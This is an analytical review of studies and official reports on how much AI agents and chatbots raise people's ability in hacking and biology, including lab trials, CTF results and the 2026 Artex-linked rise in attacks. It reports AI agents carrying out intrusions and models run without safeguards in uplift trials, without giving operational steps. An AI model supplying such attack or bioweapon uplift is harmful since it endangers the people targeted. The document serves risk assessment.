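The AI competition attracted some unusual entrants. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues, 2025) describes the winning entry, from Alias Robotics, a company running an agent it had built for hacking. An individual, 0ca, finished fifth using software they had already built for this kind of challenge, which they ran on six machines at once (*Neurogrid CTF*, 2025). Someone who does that is probably keener than the typical entrant in the human-only event, where 54 percent of the teams that attempted a challenge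 solved nothing. Team sizes weren't matched either. In *Neurogrid CTF*, diemoeve describes competing alone in the human-only event and finishing in the top four.

Differences in commitment could produce the whole gap between the AI teams and the human-only teams. Suppose serious teams solve 30 percent of the challenges and casual teams solve 5 percent, whether or not they use AI. If 60 percent of the AI teams are serious but only 10 percent of the human-only teams are, the AI teams will average 20 percent and the human-only teams 7.5 percent. Hack The Box's figures imply real averages of about 20 and 7 percent. AI surely made some difference, but the comparison can't show how much.

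The breakdown by skill has further problems. Hack The Box treats the tiers as early-career, mid-career and elite staff, but it sorted teams by their final rank and didn't measure anyone's experience. A beginner with an excellent agent would count as elite. The top 5 percent also contains only about six AI teams, compared with 48 human-only teams.

The AI teams' relative advantage in solve rates was also bound to shrink among the stronger teams. AI teams could in principle do 20 times as well as a tier of human-only teams that solves 5 percent of the challenges, but at most twice as well as a tier that solves half. The best human-only team solved all 36 challenges, so no AI team could have beaten it, and the best AI team solved 32. A falling ratio is therefore poor evidence that AI helps skilled people less.

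NeuroGrid is better evidence of what AI agents could do with little human help. 0ca solved no challenges by hand, but the agents captured 38 of the 45 flags, which is impressive even without a comparison group. However, this is weak evidence of how much AI improves a skilled hacker's own results.

### Six years of student competitions

Carnegie Mellon University runs picoCTF, a hacking competition aimed mainly at students. *Skill or Shortcut?* (Kearns, Jones and colleagues, 2026) analysed its records from 2021 to 2026. Participants solved 5 to 7 percent of the hard challenges in most years, but over 18 percent in 2026. The teams ranked 6th to 50th solved between 71 and 92 percent of the hard challenges in earlier years, with no clear trend. In 2026, every team in that range solved all of them. Nearly half of active first-time participants solved at least one hard challenge in 2026, compared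 with 20 to 26 percent in 2021, 2023 and 2024.

The most striking change is in speed. The median time before any team solved a hard challenge fell from around 40 minutes in 2025 to 5 minutes in 2026, but this measures only the fastest team on each challenge. One team with a good agent could have caused the whole drop even if the other 2,977 teams had worked as before. The overall solve rate is more informative because it covers every team.

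A before-and-after record like this can establish that something changed and roughly when. It can't establish the cause without ruling out everything else that changed at the same time. Kearns and colleagues consider three alternatives to AI:

- The challenges might have been easier. They say that the difficulty was stable, but the 2026 challenges were new, and nobody gave them to a group working without AI.
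- The answers might have leaked. In earlier leaks, weaker teams solved challenges in clusters some time after the start. In 2026, the fast solves came immediately, which makes a leak unlikely.
- The participants might have been more talented. Kearns and colleagues reply that talent would have raised everyone's results, whereas returning participants improved less than they used to.

The last reply is weak. Before AI tools were widely available, 84 percent of returning participants improved their position relative to the field. After 2023, only 41 percent did. But a student who doubles the number of challenges they solve can still drop in the rankings if the newcomers improve more. The 84 percent figure also comes entirely from people who competed in 2021 and again in 2022, when picoCTF had an expanded track for beginners. A large intake of beginners would have made it easier for returning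 students to move up.

AI is still the most likely main cause. Some participants were certainly using agents, because they wrote to the organisers to say that their agents had submitted fake flags found online. Kearns and colleagues acknowledge that their data doesn't directly show which students used AI on which challenge. Without that information, the data can't provide an uplift figure for any skill level.

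ChatGPT had been available for more than three years before the 2026 competition, but the solve rate for hard challenges barely changed until then. It jumped as agents became good enough to complete whole challenges. sylvie, who helped organise another competition in 2026, recalls that many players believed early that year that it had become impossible to place well without AI. RAND's researchers saw a similar jump on their own tasks when they replaced 2025 chatbots with a 2026 agent.

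### Who gains most

*Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence than NeuroGrid's rankings that AI mainly helps beginners. In the study, 24 novices and 24 experts tried to work out what two unfamiliar programs did, a skill called reverse engineering. Each person had AI help with one program, chosen at random, and worked on the other without it. With AI, novices gained understanding about 98 percent faster, which brought them level with the experts. The experts improved only slightly, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. They averaged less than 5 points out of 8 for understanding, so they had plenty of room to improve.

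Those participants used models from the GPT-4o generation, mostly to explain or label one piece of code at a time. An expert can often read that code unaided, so an explanation saves little time. An agent that spends hours trying ways into a network does work that would take up much of an expert's day. This difference probably explains why the experienced testers in the Yu trial gained so much, although the two studies also set different tasks. The idea that AI mainly helps beginners may have been roughly right for chatbots but wrong for agents.

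Nobody has yet properly tested whether the best testers gain more or less from AI than less skilled ones. Yu and colleagues found that a group of mostly experienced testers gained a lot, but they didn't report the gains separately by experience, and each of their groups had only three people in the most experienced category.

Experience with AI may also matter as much as experience with hacking. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) followed 41 participants in a live university competition. Some who knew little about hacking but had often used AI for security problems achieved competitive scores, while some who knew more about hacking but had little practice with AI solved few challenges. However, people who knew more about hacking generally wrote better prompts. An autonomous agent given the same challenges would have come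 second overall, at a cost of $96.

In both the penetration-testing trial and NeuroGrid, the highest score went to someone working without AI. NeuroGrid had eight times as many human-only teams as teams with AI, which gave them more chances to produce an exceptional result, but the two groups in the trial were the same size. The trial's testers without AI also made 16 findings that nobody in the AI group made, 11 of them of high or critical severity. At least with the models in these two studies, a company that defended itself only against what AI-assisted attackers tend to find would have missed some serious weaknesses.

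## Biology trials, where there are almost no attacks to count

Researchers can compare hacking experiments with thousands of real break-ins, but they have almost no real attacks to compare with biology trials. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) cites a database of plots by terrorists and other non-state groups. It lists 89 biological plots in which someone apparently meant to release an agent. In 23 of them someone did, and none of those releases caused 100 or more casualties.

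Zero out of 89 is compatible with a true rate of anywhere from zero to about 4 percent per plot, which is too wide a range to serve as a baseline for measuring a change. Waiting for more data wouldn't help much. If a mass-casualty attack happened once every 50 years on average (an invented rate) and AI doubled that rate, the chance of seeing none in the next ten years would fall only from 82 percent to 67 percent.

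AI developers see some suspicious requests. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) discusses five cases, disclosed by Anthropic in September, in which scientists used Claude for biological research that could have harmful uses. Five cases chosen by one company can't show how common such use is. Claims about AI and biological weapons therefore rest almost entirely on experiments.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

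The largest experiment with real laboratory work ran between June and August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

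Each participant had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Nobody told them which procedures to follow, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The five tasks together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but used a harmless virus that can't reproduce on its own. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

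Before the trial, the researchers publicly registered completing all three core tasks as their main outcome. Four people with AI (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent) did so. The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.759, far above the usual 0.05 threshold), so the main outcome gave no sign that AI helped. But if two more people in the AI group had finished, its rate would have been 7.8 percent, higher than the other group's.

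*Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, gives the results for each task.

| Task | Success with AI | Success with internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring out small amounts of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling pieces of DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
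| Measuring genetic material | 10% | 7% |
| **All three core tasks** | 5% | 7% |

The main outcome had a floor effect, as did the harder chains in RAND's hacking trial. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. The actual rates were so low that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The few people who finished may also have needed AI least. If success on one core task had been unrelated to success on the others, the rates in the table would have produced only one or two finishers per group. The groups actually had four and five, so success was concentrated in a few able people.

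AI's clearest benefit was in growing cells, where the AI group succeeded about six days earlier on average. But most people completed that task without AI. They got stuck on assembling the DNA and producing the virus, so even a large improvement in growing cells could help few additional people finish.

### Progress short of the finish

Hong and colleagues also broke four of the tasks into smaller steps and looked at how far people got. The AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 steps. A Bayesian analysis, which combines the data with starting assumptions to estimate how likely an effect is, put the probability that AI helped people get further at 81 to 96 percent, depending on the task.

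This is decent evidence that AI gave some help, though weaker than 21 out of 22 makes it sound. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the first four, so an early lead carries over into the later counts. The percentages are also probabilities that AI helped at all, so even a tiny benefit would count. As in RAND's trial, part of the benefit may have been getting beginners started.

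The researchers estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis afterwards because so few people had finished. The upper end of the interval is probably the most useful number in the study, since it makes a fivefold or tenfold effect from mid-2025 models unlikely.

### Much larger gains on a computer

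A study published the same month seems to contradict this. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology questions and programming tasks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. They report that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet (95 percent interval, 2.63 to 6.87).

The 4.16 is an odds ratio, so "times more accurate" is slightly wrong. The odds of a correct answer are the chance of getting it right divided by the chance of getting it wrong. Novices' accuracy rose from about 5 percent without AI to a little over 17 percent with it, so it was roughly three and a half times as high, but they still got more than four in five questions wrong. The distinction would matter much more on easier questions. If novices had got half of them right unaided, the same odds ratio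 would mean a rise to 81 percent, or 1.6 times as high.

The study is also smaller than it looks, because many of its answers come from the same ten people. They had no science background and did all the written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between working with and without AI. The other 47 participants had science backgrounds and could program, and typically did one task each. Some of the participants had experience testing language models.

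Even so, the gain is large and appears on seven of the eight sets of tasks. On the eighth, a long virology task, people scored 58 percent without AI and 53 percent with it, a difference too small to mean much. Everyone doing that task received the key scientific paper, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed AI's advantage in finding information. If so, the uplift depended on what the control group had, as in the phishing experiments. But they also accidentally left out part of the instructions for this task, so that explanation remains uncertain.

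### Why both results can be true

The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) compares the two studies and concludes that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for laboratory work. The choice of models can't explain the difference, because both studies used largely the same generation of models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

A written question tests whether someone can find or work out an answer, and a novice can copy a correct one from a model without understanding it. In a laboratory, the novice also has to carry out the procedure, keep the samples clean and notice when something looks wrong. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because hand movements are easier to learn by watching. Scoring also matters, because the computer study counted each correct answer, whereas the main outcome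 of the laboratory trial gave no credit to someone who completed two core tasks and failed the third.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos, a US government laboratory. In early tests, a version of ChatGPT that could use video and audio kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had none.

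They switched to ChatGPT o1 for the pilot, in which ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make harmless bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. Three of the five with AI finished on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without. If AI made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would still occur about a quarter of the time. Experts helped anyone in either group who got stuck, which makes the control group's result hard to interpret. The count after two attempts is also uncertain, because the paper reports three successes out of five for the control group but describes individual results that add up to two. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend using such studies to learn how AI helps, and they don't think formal significance tests suit studies of this kind.

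### Bad advice or clumsy hands

Lack of manual skill only partly explains the larger trial's result. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined participants' chats and notebooks for the DNA assembly task and found that only 29 people in the AI group had a plan that could have worked. Fifty-six had appeared to choose the right materials, but many of them had ordered several options and then used the wrong ones. Because only 12 succeeded at the bench, the higher figure had made hands-on work look like the main obstacle.

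Twelve successes out of 29 is 41 percent, about twice the 21 percent that the original count implied. The models had often given wrong advice, and novices had no way of knowing it was wrong. If all 60 people who ordered materials had had a workable plan and succeeded at that 41 percent rate, about 25 would have completed the task, or 32 percent of the AI group instead of 16 percent. That estimate is probably too high, since the people who had a good plan may also have been better at laboratory work. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans report that 2026 models no longer make these mistakes, and they expect that a new trial could find more uplift.

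Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), of the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that people treat two kinds of know-how as one. Basic techniques take days or weeks to learn, while learning to diagnose a problem nobody has documented takes years. They think the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic kind.

The trial partly supports them. More than half of the people without AI managed to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor. But most participants with a workable plan for assembling DNA still failed, and eight weeks is longer than Jia and colleagues say it takes to learn manual techniques. Neither bad advice nor lack of practice explains the result by itself.

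### Trials of written plans

AI developers have mostly run a different kind of trial, which tests people's written plans. In Anthropic's trials, people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. In their July 2026 comparison of studies, Gupta and colleagues reported a 2.53-fold uplift for Claude Opus 4 and a 1.70-fold uplift for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, with eight to ten people in each group.

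These are ratios of graders' scores. If the plans had a maximum score, the control group must have averaged less than 40 percent of it for a 2.53-fold improvement to be possible. With groups this small, one person can also change the result a lot. Suppose eight people without AI averaged 20 out of 100 and those with AI averaged 50.6, a ratio of 2.53. If one of the eight had scored 60 instead of 20, the ratio would have been 2.02.

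Anthropic concluded in its *System card* (2025), from this and other tests, that it couldn't rule out a higher level of risk for Opus 4, so it released the model with stricter safeguards. That is a reasonable use of a small trial, since acting on a false alarm does much less harm than missing a real danger, but it doesn't make 2.53 a good estimate. Anthropic did publish a trial, while the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) lists none for the six other developers it covers.

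Gupta and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon, ran a much larger planning trial on an unreleased model. It had 527 participants across four types of weapon, 139 of them in biology. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones AI had helped with. The trial found no material uplift in biology, but it counted an improvement as material only if it was statistically significant and covered at least a tenth of the grading scale, both for people starting from scratch and for people revising an existing plan. A real but moderate benefit could easily fall below that threshold.

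The graders' opinions are also a weak substitute for testing the plans. For the biological plans written with AI, scientific experts put the average chance of a successful release at 7 percent, while experts on terrorism and security put it at 25 percent. No one can ethically carry out the plans to find out which group was closer.

| Trial | People | What they did | What the researchers measured | With AI, against control |
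|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 | Eight weeks of laboratory work | Completing three core tasks | 5.2% against 6.6% |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 | About three days of laboratory work | Finishing at the first attempt | 3 of 5 against 1 of 5 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 | Questions and programming | Accuracy | About 17% against 5% |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | 8–10 per group | Up to two days of planning | Graders' scores | 2.53 times as high |
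| Gupta and colleagues, biology only | 139 | One or two days of planning | Experts' ratings | No material uplift |

Of the three best-known multiples, 1.42 is therefore a ratio of success rates, 2.53 is a ratio of scores and 4.16 is a ratio of odds. Ranking them would be a mistake even if the tasks had been the same. The comparison by Gupta and colleagues also includes studies with no control group, as well as a 2024 OpenAI trial in which 100 experts and students got at most a mild benefit from GPT-4.

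### Trials with 2026 models

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the laboratory trial with 2026 models. Developers launched four new frontier models while the trial was running, according to a post by Luca Righetti, one of its senior authors, for METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four over a year, though Righetti thinks skilled staff are harder to find than money. He proposes running such trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker written tests.

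Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many of the tasks in those written tests no longer provide useful information about models, and that recent gains are concentrated in the hardest tasks.

In newer trials run by developers, participants write plans instead of doing lab work. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview includes two, one on a virology protocol and one on a catastrophic scenario. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of the card, people using Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical errors in the virology trial, against 6.6 for people using the older Claude Opus 4.6. That suggests the newer model gives noticeably better help, but a plan with four critical errors would presumably still fail, and the trial didn't test whether anyone could carry it out.

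Anthropic no longer waits for proof that its models help novices. MCNAIR, which reviewed the company's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, notes that Anthropic already treats several models as able to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic now assesses whether a model could replace or speed up experts. MCNAIR wants this tested in larger human trials and assessed independently. Experts are harder to recruit than undergraduates, and success is harder to define when the work is new.

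The safeguards have changed too. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1, the general-use version of that model, has extra protections that block some biology tasks. A trial with safeguards off, like the one in 2025, shows what a model could do for someone who got past them, so it would overstate the help most users of the public version can get.

### From uplift to the risk of an outbreak

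A laboratory result does not directly measure real-world danger. The 2025 trial supplied the equipment and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and simplified some of the work. But a real attacker could take longer than the trial's eight weeks or find a trained accomplice. The trial also did not measure how many people would attempt an attack.

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict how many novices would finish the lab work with and without AI: 30 forecasters with strong track records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median respondent expected 12 percent to finish without AI and 27 percent with it. The virologists were furthest off, expecting 30 percent without AI and 40 percent with it.

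The respondents also estimated the chance that humans would cause an outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median was 0.3 percent, and it fell to 0.2 percent once they knew the results. When Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a future trial in which 25 percent succeeded with AI and 5 percent without, the median rose to 0.7 percent. A fivefold uplift in the laboratory therefore roughly doubled the estimated risk. That would follow if about a third of the risk rose in proportion to novices' success and the rest, such as accidents in professional laboratories, didn't change.

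The trial changed the median estimate by a third, but the respondents had already disagreed by far more. In the first survey, a quarter of them put the risk at 0.005 percent or less and another quarter at 1 percent or more, a 200-fold difference. They agreed more closely after seeing the results and each other's forecasts, but that doesn't necessarily mean they became more accurate. They also predicted that only 7 percent of the AI group would succeed if someone repeated the trial with 2026 models. A new trial could test that prediction within months. The outbreak forecasts are much harder to check, because 2028 will probably pass without such an outbreak whether the true risk is 0.2 percent or 0.7 percent.

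## The rise in attacks reported in autumn 2026

Cyberattacks, unlike biological attacks, are common enough for a sudden change to show up in official records. In autumn 2026, authorities in Britain, Japan and the United States all described an increase and linked it to AI. The British and American warnings were mostly about programs that direct AI agents through an attack, especially one called Artex. The first signs of an increase had appeared in that summer's ransomware figures.

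### Ransomware from July to September

Beazley Security investigates incidents for customers of the insurer Beazley, among others. According to its *Quarterly Threat Report*, clients reported 38 percent more ransomware incidents in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. Among the subset of cases where investigators could tell how the attackers got in, the share that began with an exploited software flaw doubled from 14 to 28 percent, and the share that began with stolen credentials fell from 67 to 47 percent.

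For every 100 incidents in the second quarter, there were 138 in the third. If the percentages hold for all incidents, exploited flaws rose from 14 cases to about 39, stolen credentials went from 67 to 65, and everything else rose from 19 to 34. Attackers therefore used stolen credentials about as often as before, and exploited flaws account for roughly two thirds of the increase.

AI could have contributed to the rise in attacks without any attacker using it. Beazley Security reports that software makers are searching their own code with AI and finding flaws faster than ever. The number of published flaws rose by nearly 80 percent in one quarter, to about 37,000. Microsoft shipped more than 900 fixes in September, compared with the 50 to 150 a month that used to be normal. Criminals study the fixes to learn what the flaws were, and most companies can't install that many fixes in a month.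 A gang that exploits one of these flaws with an ordinary script has had no help from AI in carrying out the attack, but AI is still part of the reason the attack happened.

The 38 percent also depends on who Beazley Security's clients are and how readily they report incidents. The same report avoids that problem by also counting the victims that ransomware gangs name on their websites. The gangs named 2,798 during the quarter, 66 percent more than a year earlier. But gangs may invent some victims or list old ones again, as Verizon suspects.

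Beazley Security found that AI agents had carried out most of one intrusion. Investigators recovered files that the agents had used to keep notes on each stage and coordinate with each other. These files are much better evidence than a victim's opinion in a survey, but they come from a single case.

Connolly (2026), writing for the security company Emsisoft in *The State of Ransomware in Q3 2026*, also reports record ransomware activity but doubts that AI is very effective in real attacks. Connolly points out that Iran and Russia have recently attacked data centres with physical weapons, although a cyberattack would be more precise and probably cheaper. This argument is weak, because an army that wants to destroy a building may prefer a drone however good its hackers are, and criminals can choose far easier targets. Connolly was also writing in mid-October, before most of the evidence about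 Artex came out. Still, it is notable that someone at a company that sells security software didn't attribute the record to AI.

### The spread of Artex

Artex is a free program for running AI agents in security tests. According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), an alert dated 13 November, Artex's developer released it in July and attackers had started using it by August. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) gives the release month as August. The developer withdrew Artex on 8 October after reports of abuse, but other people still distribute copies.

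Beazley Security found that every month of the third quarter was busier for ransomware than any month of the second, so the rise had begun by July. Unless criminals adopted Artex earlier than the FBI thinks, something else started the rise.

The FBI reports that attackers have used Artex against organisations in at least ten sectors, and that some went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. In South Korea, attackers stole personal information on about 67,000 people from financial institutions. The FBI doesn't say how many attacks it knows of or what share succeeded.

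In early November, researchers found more than 1,600 copies of Artex's control panel exposed to the internet. The real number of installations is probably much higher, since many would be behind firewalls. This is evidence that Artex is widely used, but some of the 1,600 copies may belong to legitimate security testers or researchers, and one criminal can run several, so the count doesn't show how many attackers use it.

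The FBI also writes that Artex lets people with "minimal technical expertise" run complex operations. The alert doesn't describe a particular attacker who lacked expertise, so the best support for this claim is still RAND's test of Claude Code with simple prompts. The most common models on the attackers' own Artex installations were from the cheap DeepSeek Flash family, which includes the model that helped experienced testers so much in the Chinese trial.

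One claim in the alert appears in two versions. The FBI describes a compromise affecting customers of ConnectWise's cloud backup service that "enabled access" to more than 2,250 client organisations' accounts. Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), a reprint of the alert published on 19 November, refers instead to "attempted sign-ins" to those accounts. It isn't clear why the wording differs, but attempted sign-ins may not have succeeded. If they had worked for 1 percent of the accounts, the attackers would have got into about 23.

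### Japan's 830 reports in 16 days

The most detailed figures come from Japan, where companies must report a data breach to the Personal Information Protection Commission, the privacy regulator, within three to five days of discovering it (Nippon.com, *Double Trouble*, 2026). The monthly counts below cover breaches by unauthorised access and come from the commission's statistical note *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向*, released in late October.

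| 2026 | Reports | Reports per day | Over 1 million people affected | Number affected unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 | 6 | 5 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 | 0 | 11 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 | 1 | 15 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 | 2 | 10 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 | 5 | 15 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 | 5 | 57 |
| 1–16 October | 830 | 51.9 | 22 | 197 |

From April to June, the regulator received fewer than 200 reports a month, or fewer than 7 a day. In the first 16 days of October, it received about 52 a day. That is about nine times the spring rate, based on the exact spring figures, and five times the September rate.

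Reports were already increasing before Artex existed. The regulator received 1,256 in the previous fiscal year, or about 105 a month. If it counted them the same way, the monthly number in spring 2026 was more than 60 percent above that average. Artex might help explain the jump in October, but it can't explain the whole trend.

梅林 (2026) points out in *不正アクセスによる漏えい人数、半年余りでのべ2億6000万人に* that the counts include suspected leaks as well as confirmed ones. The counts leave out banks and telecoms companies, which report to other authorities. News coverage often led with a total of 260 million people affected since April, about twice Japan's population. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) explains that this total counts many people more than once.

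The regulator's figures don't record whether attackers used AI. The claim that they did comes from Japan's National Cybersecurity Office, which judged on 26 October that attackers had very likely used AI to research targets and break in. According to ScanNetSecurity's *今後も同種のサイバー攻撃続く恐れ* (2026), the office described attackers who search public web systems exhaustively and steal personal data soon after getting in. AI agents work this way, but a well-organised gang could do the same with ordinary scanning software.

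### The warnings of November and December

The European Commission detected an attack on its systems on 22 October and confirmed it four days later. It told the public on 19 November, after Politico broke the story. Counting attacks by the date of the news would therefore place this one in November instead of October. The attack was the first the EU had reported that used an AI tool, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI-Powered Cyberattack Targeted EU in October, Official Confirms* (2026).

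The Commission's spokesperson confirmed the use of AI but declined to name the tool. The Brussels Times' *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on internal systems* (2026) reports that an EU official told Politico the EU's cybersecurity service had identified the link to Artex. The identification is probably right, since the service had access to the affected systems, but it reaches the public only as a second-hand account from an unnamed official.

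It is hard to say how successful the attack was. *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (Martin, 2026) describes more than ten days of disruption to payroll, leave requests and medical reimbursements. Some of the disruption may have come from the Commission's decision to take services offline as a precaution. The spokesperson said investigators had found no evidence of a data breach affecting "Commission staff as a whole", which doesn't rule out a smaller one. *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack in October* (Xinhua, 2026) adds that the spokesperson wouldn't assess the scale of the attack or confirm that it was over.

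On 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which helps British organisations defend against attacks, reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Three of its staff wrote the report, a blog post titled *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. They said that organisations in several sectors were reporting incidents, and they named Artex as the main tool, followed by Cairn, PentAGI, RedAmon, Xalgorix and Darkmoon. According to Faisal (2026), in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*, some of the attacks caused downtime and others gave attackers a foothold inside a network.

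The NCSC gave no numbers, so "marked" could mean a rise from 5 incidents to 20 or from 500 to 2,000. A data scientist and an incident handler helped write the post, so the agency presumably has some kind of count that it could publish.

Some increase was also inevitable, because nobody could have used Artex before the summer. If attackers carry out 1,000 attacks a month and go from using agents in 50 of them to using agents in 400, AI-assisted attacks rise eightfold while the total stays the same. To rule this out in Britain, the NCSC would have to publish the total number of attacks as well as the number involving AI.

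The FBI issued a second warning, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), on 5 December. The bureau uses "super intelligence" to mean agents running on ordinary language models. The warning describes Artex as one example of a broader shift towards largely automated attacks, and reports campaigns since at least October against government, law enforcement and other critical sectors. It also explains how defenders can distinguish Artex from other agents. Like the NCSC, the FBI gives no count of attacks.

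### Did AI cause the jump in Japan?

Japan's reports rose too sharply to be random variation, but several things besides AI could have contributed.

**One attack on a supplier can lead to many reports.** The regulator warns that when a company stores customer data with a supplier, both may report the same break-in. An attack on a cloud provider can lead to a report from every client. *国内の個人情報漏洩・漏洩の恐れ、2026年9〜10月の主要案件で延べ1億件相当超* (三村, 2026), a tally of leaks from September and early October, lists several organisations affected through a single provider, IDCF. At September's pace, the regulator would have received about 160 reports in 16 days, which leaves roughly 670 extra reports to explain. A few providers with several hundred clients between them could account for a large part of these. The clients' data would still be at risk, but the number of successful attacks would have risen much less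 than the number of reports.

**A new software flaw could have exposed many companies at once.** Critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites, became public that autumn. BlackFog, the security company that published Harpur's *2026 Q3 Ransomware Report* (2026), announced that it had patched all its servers because of them. Japan's October surge was in attacks on web systems, so the PHP flaws are a plausible cause. The NCSC's finding that attackers were exploiting old weaknesses counts against this explanation, but only for the British cases. AI agents could also have helped attackers exploit a new flaw by finding vulnerable websites before their owners installed the fix.

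**Reporting rules probably didn't contribute to the rise.** *個人情報保護委員会、大規模な情報漏えいを受け注意喚起* (三村, 2026) reports that the regulator had previewed stricter security requirements in early October but planned to introduce them in April 2027. The government's request for incident reports from 258 infrastructure operators made the news only in November, too late to affect these figures, though it could affect later ones.

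**Companies were paying more attention.** On 6 October a minister appealed to the public about leaked data. The regulator issued an alert to businesses the next day, ministries met on 8 October, and another alert followed on 9 October. These events all fell within the 16 days and may have prompted companies to report suspicions they would otherwise have kept to themselves. The share of reports in which the number of people affected was unknown rose from 3 percent in April to 24 percent in October, which suggests that companies were reporting earlier or on weaker evidence.

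But increased attention can't easily explain the whole jump. Even without the reports where the number of people affected is unknown, there were almost 40 a day in October, against about 8 in September. Companies made nervous by the attention would mostly report more small or doubtful cases, yet there were 22 reports of leaks affecting more than a million people in those 16 days, compared with 19 in the previous six months. Some of the 22 may be duplicates from suppliers and their clients, and the numbers are preliminary. Even so, a company is unlikely to have ignored a leak that large in the spring because fewer people were talking about leaks.

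Attention can also lead people to blame AI for unrelated events. The FBI issued its first alert during a run of American outages that affected Microsoft 365, air traffic and several banks. *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) found no evidence connecting any of them to Artex.

**Some of the break-ins may have been old.** The regulator counts a breach in the month it is reported. If the alerts led companies to search their records, they could have discovered in October a break-in from June. A burst of such discoveries would be followed by a drop in reports. The regulator's figures stop on October 16, but large companies, including Sony Life, All Nippon Airways and the owner of Muji, were still disclosing possible leaks at the end of the month.

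Most of the data needed to separate these explanations would be in the companies' own reports or in the investigators' files.

| Explanation | What to check | Expected result if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| One supplier, many reports | Number of separate break-ins behind the 830 reports | Far fewer break-ins than reports |
| A new software flaw | The way in and the software version in each case | Most victims ran the same flawed software |
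| More attention | Number of reports on each day of October | A jump after 6 October |
| Late discovery | The date when each break-in began | Many began months earlier |
| Attackers using AI agents | Logs from a random sample of cases, including cases from spring | Signs of agents in most of the October cases and few of the spring ones |

The regulator could probably publish the daily counts immediately. If it was already receiving 50 reports a day on 1 October, the government's appeals didn't cause the rise. Checking for AI agents would take longer, because someone would have to examine the logs without knowing which month each case came from. Otherwise they might look harder for AI in the October cases.

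### Why this evidence is better than earlier claims

The people making these claims had examined attacks that used AI, which respondents to ransomware surveys mostly couldn't do. Verizon's breach figures for 2025 didn't record AI use. Artex produces a lot of conspicuous traffic, and according to the FBI it sometimes leaves its name in the victim's logs. Investigators have also examined installations that attackers controlled. They can therefore connect the tool, the attack and the victim, which usually isn't possible with Anthropic's account data or a victim survey.

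The less specific signs are weaker evidence. The FBI lists deciding fast and quickly changing failed requests as typical of AI agents, but a well-written script can do both. Attackers can also remove or fake a program's name.

The reports are more credible because they come from several countries, and mostly from agencies with nothing to sell. An agency may still benefit from a frightening threat, but the NCSC wrote that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

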